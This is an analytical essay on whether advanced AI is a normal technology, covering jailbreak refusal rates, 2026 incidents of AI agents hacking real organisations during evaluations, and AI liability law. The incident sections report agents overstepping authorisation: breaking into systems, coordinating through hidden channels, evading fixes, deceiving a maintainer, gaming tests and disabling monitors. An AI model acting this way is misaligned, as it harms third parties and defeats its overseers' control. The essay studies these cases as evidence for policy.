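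### From ability to likelihood

A capability threshold measures how hazardous a model is, not how likely it is to cause harm. METR could therefore judge the risk from Anthropic's July models to be low even though the models may have crossed such a threshold.

A high refusal rate isn't enough to stop an attacker who can keep trying. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, so 8.5% got through. If an attacker made ten independent attempts with that chance each time, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused 59% of the requests, it would be over 99%. These probabilities don't predict how often attackers will succeed. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses a request once will often refuse a similar one. OpenAI also made the requests deliberately difficult and ran the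 tests without the extra classifiers that protect the product.

The same ability can also reduce harm. OpenAI said it was telling the software's maintainers about the two previously unknown flaws that Astra used in the V8 test. If they fix the flaws before an attacker finds them, Astra will have made Chrome's users safer, although its rating will still be Critical.

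## Whether incidents show a new kind of hazard

In 2026 AI agents broke into real companies and a government website without anyone's authorisation. Several did so during the kind of test that OpenAI and Anthropic use to classify their models. METR's president told senators that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Four of the incidents have fairly detailed records.

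### What the agents did

The largest incident was the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it without knowing who was responsible, according to The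 Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI traced it to its own tests four days later.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, so the counts of agents don't depend only on OpenAI's claims. But the three had only six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. They left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They didn't assess the damage or the company's safeguards.

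OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Anthropic's models broke into three organisations. In the worst case, Claude Opus 4.7 took a company's credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to gain further access. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. This account is Anthropic's own, though the company said it was planning an outside review with METR.

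In June an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI says the agent obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names but no patient records. Government emails described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* show that Australian officials confirmed the security flaw themselves and rated the impact "low". They learned of the breach only when OpenAI emailed them in September. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, the company has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, so the well-documented cases are a small part of the total.

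The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident in July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic and stopped the tests within about an hour, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

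None of these incidents stands out for the damage it caused. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) places the Medicare breach alongside a list of ordinary Australian data breaches, including one at the prescription service MediSecure that exposed the health and personal information of about 12.9 million people. If the 2026 incidents show a new kind of hazard, it must be because of how the harm came about.

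### Security failure or pursuit of a goal

One reading is that the incidents were familiar security failures, in which a program used access that somebody had left unsecured. The remedy would be to close such gaps, limit permissions and monitor the logs. The other reading is that the harm came from the agents' pursuit of a goal, which ordinary software doesn't have. Pursuing a goal here means trying one method after another until something produces the result, including methods that nobody supplied, and it doesn't require desires. A computer worm also spreads without a person directing it, but only in the ways its author programmed.

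Each incident contains evidence for both:

| Incident | Evidence of a security failure | Evidence of goal pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI ran the tests without its usual monitors, and staff had seen warning signs since late May | Agents found new routes after staff closed old ones, and some carried on after writing that the attack was probably unauthorised |
| Anthropic's tests | Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them | Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real |
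| Medicare portal | The portal was an old system with a flaw that anyone could use without a password | The task was research, and the agent worked around the portal's refusals |
| AISI's tests | AISI deliberately allowed internet access and set no rule against deceiving people | The agent used deception that nobody had asked for |

Anthropic's incidents fit the security reading best. The company had instructed its models to break into a target and had wrongly told them that everything within reach was simulated. It describes the result as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". That seems right for most of what happened, though less so for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says this model assumed the real company was part of the exercise, but its detailed account gives that reasoning for only two of the four runs. The research model worked out that its target was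 real and stopped. Anthropic sees this as a hopeful sign for newer models, but acknowledges that three incidents aren't an experiment.

The Hugging Face incident is harder to explain as a simple failure to secure access, because the agents kept looking for flaws after staff had fixed some. Ordinary programs don't do this. In early July, OpenAI's security team blocked one of the agents' routes and rebuilt the service they were misusing, which also erased their messages. By July 8, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in new test runs had found another way to communicate and another way onto the internet.

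The tasks and the training seem to have caused much of the incident. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of the tasks were impossible. Those 198 were 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed among themselves during the incident. The agents kept going when a sensible employee would have reported that the assignment was broken, and OpenAI found that an earlier training run had sometimes rewarded them for cheating. They gained nothing by attacking Hugging Face. Most already had the answer they needed and were trying to get past a second check that OpenAI's scoring software didn't perform.

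None of this shows that the agents had goals of their own. OpenAI had assigned the goal, and Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Some agents did drop their own tasks to gather passwords and information for what they called the "swarm", but this grew out of the effort to pass the test. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. A system can therefore be hazardous without forming independent goals, and both sides of the AGI debate agree that current models don't form them.

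The Medicare breach did the least damage of the three actual break-ins but is the best evidence of goal pursuit, because OpenAI hadn't asked the agent to hack anything. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". When a website refuses an ordinary data-collection program, the program normally records an error or tries the same request again. Even so, better security on the portal would probably have stopped this agent, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer called the breach "not super-sophisticated".

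AISI's evidence is striking but easy to overstate. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. But most of the actions came from a single line of activity by one agent, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The runs therefore weren't independent, and 21% isn't a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would act this way. Some of the instructions also wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution, but this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes did the same when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI still doesn't know how far the agent recognised that it was dealing with real people.

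Ordinary security already deals with human intruders, who pursue goals, so the two readings recommend many of the same measures but differ on where to apply them. A company that regards an agent as a program checks that it works, while one that regards it as a possible intruder watches it the whole time, expecting it to look for security gaps even while doing the company's own work. AISI now takes the second approach and advises evaluators to assume that a capable model may try to exceed its remit.

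OpenAI offers some evidence that this would be enough. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. With the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some tests. These are the company's own estimates, made with hindsight. The instructions work by changing what the model tries to do, not by blocking its actions, so the large drop is good news about prevention but also evidence that the model's behaviour was part of the cause. Even a much lower rate might have left a few attackers among the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, and in July one agent's discovery soon reached hundreds of others.

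Better evidence would come from finding out what caused the behaviour. The Decoder describes METR's proposal for independent investigations into whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether an agent would have gone further in other circumstances. If correcting the rewards in training removed the behaviour, securing the network would have been only part of the solution. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that, after a later incident in October, OpenAI couldn't say whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or tended to evade monitoring.

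### The comparison with older bug-finding tools

Narayanan and Kapoor made their case about security before the incidents. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they note that many readers accept their view of AI's economic effects but not of its dangers. One of these readers, Derek Thompson, thinks the dangers may justify extraordinary regulation.

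Kapoor and Narayanan rely partly on a precedent. For years, programmers have had fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until one makes it crash, and symbolic execution engines, which work out which inputs would trigger a flaw. These tools find more flaws than any person could, and anyone can download them. Attackers could use them too, but defenders benefited more because they had fuller access to their own systems. Kapoor made a similar comparison on the AI Summer podcast in April, when people were alarmed by the number of flaws that Claude Mythos had found. Because society absorbed the earlier tools without restricting them, he and Narayanan doubt that language models need restrictions now.

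The fuzzing precedent is a good argument against the view that superhuman bug-finding is dangerous in itself, but it is less useful for judging an agent that also exploits the bugs it finds. A fuzzer typically produces a list of crashes, and a person then has to work out which ones matter and how to use one in an attack. OpenAI's agents carried out the whole attack on Hugging Face, from finding the flaws to taking the data. They attacked the company to look for clues to their assigned task, whereas a fuzzer tests only the program it is given.

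The defenders' advantage exists only where someone is able to use it, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are badly protected. In the Medicare portal case, OpenAI's warning sat unread for almost 36 hours in an inbox meant for such reports. The agency took the portal offline more than five days after the email arrived, and an attacker with the same information could have acted during that time.

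### Resilience or restriction

Kapoor and Narayanan consider a government intervention more extraordinary the more of these features it has:

1. It is precautionary, restricting an activity because of harm that people expect instead of harm that has occurred.
2. It restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
3. It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

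They don't rule such measures out, but they want a stronger justification for each feature. They place voluntary testing before a model's release low on the scale and consider export controls on chips modest. Requiring a licence for every new model would rank much higher.

Kapoor and Narayanan object to strict controls mainly because they think the controls wouldn't last. Nuclear non-proliferation has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it has worked as well as it has because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that freely downloadable models are only months behind the best private ones, so a government that wanted to keep a dangerous ability from spreading would have to restrict more and more models and research. They also recall that the American government once treated encryption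 software as a weapon for export purposes and criminally investigated a programmer who released some, though encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping.

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Against cyberattacks, that means paying people who report flaws, fixing the flaws faster and giving hospitals and schools the help that technology companies already have. Against biological attacks, it means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures help whether or not the attacker used AI. But they need money and cooperation from many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is bad at organising this, so their policy depends on improvements in government that may not happen.

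Kapoor and Narayanan were writing about people who misuse AI, but the four incidents of 2026 had no malicious user. Developers or evaluators were running the agents themselves, with fewer safeguards than customers get. A ban on releasing dangerous models to the public wouldn't have prevented any of the incidents, but rules about how companies contain and monitor their agents might have. By Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria, such rules need not be very extraordinary, because the break-ins have already happened, the companies running the agents would bear the cost, and a legislature could pass the rules in the normal way.

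### Harm that leaves no time to learn

People who favour stronger precautions reply that resilience works best when society can survive its first mistakes. Computer worms did billions of dollars of damage, and engineers responded with better browsers, operating systems and updates. Nobody could count on a similar second chance after a pandemic that killed millions. Thompson adds that a model's dangerous abilities can surprise even its developers, which makes it hard to know which dangers to prepare for.

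The incidents support part of this argument. Anthropic's earliest break-ins were in April, but the company didn't find them until July. OpenAI's staff saw an agent using the hidden message board in late May, almost two months before the company connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. AISI reacted much faster, but still three days after its agents' unsanctioned activity began. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on an alert person. The damage was limited partly because the agents were looking for answers to tests and research questions. Someone could give a similar agent a more destructive goal.

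But these incidents were all small enough to learn from, and the developers and AISI changed their practices afterwards. The incidents are evidence that agents can act faster than organisations notice, but not that the resulting harm would be catastrophic. Kapoor and Narayanan can also answer that governments could build resilience before a disaster, for example by starting to screen DNA orders properly now. Their opponents can reply that screening protects only against routes that somebody has thought of, and OpenAI's agents used several previously unknown flaws.

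The practical disagreement is partly about how much a delay is worth. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run, but they think it would gain a few months at most. A delay that short would hardly justify a licensing system if the likely harm is another Medicare breach, but it could be very valuable before an engineered pandemic if governments used the time to prepare the laboratories, hospitals and networks that would have to cope.

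## How the law sorts AI systems

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States sort AI systems by whether they are products, how much computing power went into training them, how much revenue their developers have, what they can do, or what people use them for. None of the main AI laws in either place depends on whether a system is AGI. A company can therefore face a lawsuit over a defective chatbot and also have to publish how it manages the risk that the same model will help someone build a weapon.

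Laws that sort AI systems by use mostly ignore the underlying model. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has a "high-risk" class that includes software for ranking job applicants, whichever model the software runs on. The EU has postponed the duties for that class until December 2027 or later. Colorado also passed a use-based law in 2024, but in May 2026 it replaced that law with one based on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC complained that this removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The most important rules for frontier models themselves are product liability law and newer laws about dangerous models.

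### The chatbot as a product

Under negligence law, an injured person has to show that a company was careless. Under strict product liability, the company can be liable however careful it was, but the person still has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Applying strict product liability to a chatbot classifies it as ordinary technology in the narrow sense, because it puts the chatbot in the same legal class as products such as kettles.

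The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) includes software in its definition of a product, alongside electricity and raw materials. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When courts judge this, they have to consider whether the product can keep learning after its sale. A manufacturer remains responsible for faulty updates that it controls, and it can't exclude its liability by contract. The directive exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside a business.

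Suppose a health chatbot tells a woman to take ten times the normal dose of a drug, and she ends up in hospital. She has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, which could be very hard with a neural network. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes the chatbot was defective. If technical complexity still makes the proof excessively difficult, she only needs to show that a defect is likely. The company can challenge these presumptions. It can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states can restrict this defence.

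The company might also argue that her harm came from a sentence rather than from the software. According to the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, information is not a product. A court would then have to decide whether a wrong answer is more like a misprint in a medical book or a malfunction in a machine.

Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to private property and data. Hugging Face, for instance, couldn't use it to claim for the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

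The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which left out products launched on that day, because the 1985 directive covers only earlier ones. A correction published in May 2026 fixed this. A chatbot on sale before 9 December probably stays under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software, at least until an update substantially changes the chatbot.

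In the United States, state courts have developed most product liability law. The best-known ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had spent months talking to chatbots that played fictional characters on Character Technologies' app. The defendants argued that product liability didn't apply because the app was a service.

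The judge allowed part of the product claim. American courts don't usually treat words and ideas as products, but a Florida court had already held that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product for claims about its design. The judge applied the same distinction, so Garcia could sue over design choices, such as not checking users' ages and giving the characters human mannerisms, but not over "ideas or expressions within the app".

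This distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a video game, where people write the characters' lines. A chatbot's words come from its training and instructions, which are also design choices. If a chatbot character encourages a teenager to withdraw from his family, his parents' lawyers will argue that this is a design defect, while the company will defend it as expression.

The ruling is weak evidence of how such cases will end. At that stage, the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so she didn't find that the app was defective. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reports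 that the companies settled several similar cases at the same time. A settlement means that no jury or appeal court tests the legal argument. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warns that early wins like Garcia's may offer plaintiffs "false hope".

### Laws for dangerous models

The EU's AI Act has a separate class for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model belongs in it if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold, based on evidence such as test results and the number of business users. Developers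 of models in this class must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is a milder successor to a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The heaviest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

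The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

1. Give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
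3. Evade the control of its developer or user.

Information doesn't count if people could get it in much the same form elsewhere. The developers' idea of uplift involves a similar comparison.

California leaves large developers to decide which models pose such a risk. Each must write, publish and follow its own framework, including the thresholds it uses to recognise dangerous abilities, such as OpenAI's High and Critical. The state itself classifies models by computing power and developers by revenue. The law turns commitments that companies used to make voluntarily into legal obligations, but it doesn't require any particular level of safety.

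Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. Most of the definition concerns death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the agents' break-ins of 2026 are not known to have caused any of these. A break-in could still qualify if the model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, but not if the developer had designed the test to provoke that behaviour.

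New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws:

| Measure | What it covers | Main requirement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk class | Models presumed to qualify above 10²⁵ operations, or chosen by the Commission | Test models and reduce risks | In force, with fines possible |
| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for large developers | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 15 days | In force |
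| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | The same, plus a yearly outside audit | Starts 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Federal export rule | Weights of closed models above 10²⁶ operations | Get a licence to send them abroad | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed it | Internal controls and outside auditors | Voluntary |

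New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The amendments aligned its scope with that of California's law and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Illinois has the same maximum penalties but is the only one of the three states that requires independent audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The version of the bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer and entitles them to see unredacted documents. But the developer can redact the auditor's report before publishing it, as Anthropic did with METR's review. The auditor checks whether the company has complied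 with the law and its own framework, so a company whose framework sets lax thresholds could pass.

The fines are small for companies of this size. OpenAI brings in about $10 billion a quarter, or $3 million about every 40 minutes. Bad publicity, or a lawsuit that quotes the auditor's report, would probably worry the company more than a fine.

The federal export rule lasted four months. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration required licences to send the weights of the most powerful closed models abroad, with exceptions for companies from the United States and its close allies. The rule treated these weights like sensitive military technology. It exempted models whose weights anyone could download, because a licence can't control something that is already public. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best downloadable ones. In May, two days before companies had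 to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29, 2026, has no legal force. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Breaking the agreement may embarrass a company, but it doesn't carry the civil penalty that a company can face for skipping the Illinois audit.

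Congress could still override the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, also uses the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and would stop states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, one of its sponsors proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by December 2, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but didn't repeal any of them.

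### Classifying two models

Meta published enough information about Llama 3.1 405B, one of the best models of 2024, for anyone to check how it should be classified. A common estimate of training computation multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens in the training data, then by six, because training requires about six operations per weight for each token. The model has 405 billion weights and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

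6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the same figure. It is 3.8 times the EU threshold, so the AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. Because Meta released the model before the duties began, the company has until August 2027 to comply. California doesn't classify the model as a frontier model. Meta would have to use another 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune it before it reached the state's threshold.

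The research group Epoch AI has estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is 50 times the EU threshold and five times California's, so only a large error in the estimate would change either result. xAI also meets California's revenue test, because the law counts affiliates and the social network X, an xAI affiliate, takes in well over $500 million a year.

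Outsiders can disagree about even this simple test. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that no current model reaches California's threshold and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above existing models. Epoch's estimate contradicts the first claim. Meta's figure contradicts the second, since it puts Llama 3.1 within a factor of three of the threshold. Companies often don't publish the numbers that would settle these disputes.

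### Why computing power is a poor measure of danger

Lawmakers base the threshold on computing power because a developer can calculate it before training starts, while a dangerous ability may become apparent only afterwards. SB 53 directs the state's technology department to favour definitions that are simple, predictable and verifiable by outsiders. Larger training runs have also tended to produce more capable models, so the threshold is a reasonable way to decide which models deserve a closer look, though it is much less suitable for deciding which are safe to ignore.

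Fixed compute thresholds become less reliable as training becomes more efficient. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer could match the performance of a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only 10²⁵ about 27 months later. The later model would fall far below California's threshold and right at the edge of the EU's. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is about 5 to 14 months, so this could take from a year and a half to nearly four years.

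Even within one company, a more capable model can take less computation to train. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than the older and generally less capable GPT-4.5. A legal threshold set between those two amounts would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model on a large one's answers so that it picks up many of the same abilities at a fraction of the cost. New York's original law covered such models if they cost more than $5 million to distil, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The final version uses California's definition, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains, and that definition has no such clause.

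Computing power at the time of use doesn't count either, although it can greatly affect performance. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 varied more than threefold with its reasoning effort, without any extra training.

The kind of training data also affects the danger, because a model designed to work with genes can be useful to a weapon maker even if it lacks general abilities such as writing. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, set a general reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations but lowered it to 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

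California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may become catastrophically dangerous, and that the state may then need another law. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the technology department, starting by January 2027. The EU is better prepared for a small but dangerous model, because the Commission can add one to the systemic-risk class without new legislation.

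### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

American courts can treat some activities as especially dangerous without a new statute. If a construction company blasts rock and cracks a neighbour's house, it usually has to pay for the damage even if it took every sensible precaution. The neighbour doesn't have to show that the company was careless or that a product was defective.

The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of such law, sets two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Cars kill far more people than blasting, but driving is in common usage, so an injured pedestrian normally has to prove the driver was careless.

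Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants courts or legislatures to apply this doctrine to the training and deployment of advanced AI. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that negligence law gives developers too little reason to be safe. A victim normally has to identify a precaution the developer should have taken. If nobody knows how to make a powerful model reliably safe, a developer can follow every accepted practice, cause harm anyway, and not have to compensate the victim. Strict liability would make the developer pay, which would give it a reason to invest in better safety methods or wait until they exist.

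Compensation alone can't cover a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer. Suppose a company worth $100 billion releases a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected liability is only $10 million. Weil proposes making up the difference with punitive damages, payments beyond the victim's loss, in smaller cases that the precautions against catastrophe would also have prevented. If the company could expect ten such cases, each would need $99 million in punitive damages to cover the missing $990 million.

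Weil's proposal is a clever way to charge for a disaster before it happens, but a court would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of a hundred, and the damages would vary by about as much. Weil also proposes compulsory insurance, which would give insurers a reason to make such estimates, though they wouldn't have much more data than the court.

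The incidents of 2026 only partly support Weil. They show that AI agents can do harm that nobody intended, but the doctrine requires a highly significant risk of *physical* harm that remains despite reasonable care. The agents caused no known physical harm, and OpenAI had been running its tests without the usual monitors. A victim could probably have sued under ordinary negligence law.

The common-usage condition is a bigger obstacle, because more than a billion people use ChatGPT every week. Weil's proposal concerns developers, though, and only a few companies train frontier models. But the Restatement's commentary treats sending electricity through a town's wires as common usage, even though often only one company does it, because the wires reach almost every home. A court could easily apply the same reasoning to a chatbot that reaches almost every phone. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison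 of AI with electricity, which they use to argue that AI is a normal technology, would then help protect developers from strict liability.

The doctrine is a much better fit for models that the public doesn't use. When a company trains an unreleased model or tests its hacking ability, the company's customers aren't connected to that work as they are to an electricity supply, and few other companies do anything similar. A court could apply strict liability to that work and leave the released chatbot to product liability law. But courts have traditionally reserved the doctrine for activities such as blasting, so a judge might prefer to leave such a large change to legislators.

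Weil's proposal would make even careful developers pay for harm, but some legislators want to limit developers' liability. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026, would protect a frontier developer from liability for critical harms if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that was careless but not reckless could then avoid paying.

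## Observations that would tell the classifications apart

The three labels rest on factual claims, for example about whether AI will transform the economy in the next decade. A court can't settle these claims the way it can decide that a chatbot is a product, but evidence can make them more or less likely. Much of the news about AI barely changes how likely they are, because people with opposite views had expected it.

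### How an observation changes the odds

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over a rival:

likelihood ratio = chance of the observation if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of the observation if the rival is true

Multiplying the old odds on the hypothesis by this ratio gives the new odds.

A fast view holds that AI will take over AI research and progress will then accelerate dramatically, while a slow view holds that bottlenecks outside the laboratory will keep the change gradual. In an example with illustrative numbers, an investor gives the fast view a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. She watches whether AI capabilities improve at three times their 2025 pace throughout 2028, which she thinks has a 60% chance of happening if the fast view is right and a 10% chance if the slow view is right. The likelihood ratio is therefore 6. If it happens, her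 odds become 6 to 4, and her confidence in the fast view rises to 60%. If it doesn't, the ratio is 40% ÷ 90%, or 0.44, and her confidence falls to 10%.

Now suppose she hears that a model got almost full marks on a well-known benchmark. She would have put the chance of that at 95% on the fast view and 90% on the slow one. The ratio is 1.06, which raises her probability for the fast view from 20% to 21%. Ten such results would raise it to about 30% if they were independent, but they aren't, because one improvement to a model can raise its scores on many tests.

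A researcher comparing the classifications has to choose her numbers before she sees the result, because afterwards it's easy to believe that her own side expected it all along. She also has to test separately whether each label applies, rather than which of the three fits best, because one system can fit several.

### What both sides already expect

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in which writers from both sides set out what they agree on. Some of them had spent two days at a workshop that July looking for a strong disagreement about the near future, and were surprised when they couldn't find one. They define "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, only faster and more cheaply.

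| Question | Authors of *AI 2027* | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI saturate most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028? | Possibly | Possibly |
| Could AI still fail at booking a flight in late 2029? | Yes | Yes |
| When will such failures end? | Plausibly within five years, probably within ten | Probably much later |
| When will strong AGI arrive? | Median guesses of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Not soon, and people will still beat AI at many jobs for at least 50 years |
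| What would produce it? | AI that automates AI research | A long feedback loop with the real world |

The first two rows show why much of the news in 2026 did little to settle the disagreement. The joint authors had said that a single system might saturate ARC-AGI-3 by 2027 or 2028. Astra did so in 2026, with OpenAI's memory features switched on. The early date may slightly favour the fast view, but neither side had to change its mind.

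Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027* about what a high benchmark score means. They think benchmarks have poor construct validity, so a model could fix software bugs at a superhuman rate in a test and still be unable to replace a software engineer. *AI 2027* accepts that there is a gap between test scores and real work but treats it as smaller. It regards RE-Bench and HCAST, two sets of research and software tasks, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

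Both sides also expected AI systems to remain misaligned, often in ways that tests don't detect. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are therefore good evidence of a hazard but don't help decide between the fast and slow views.

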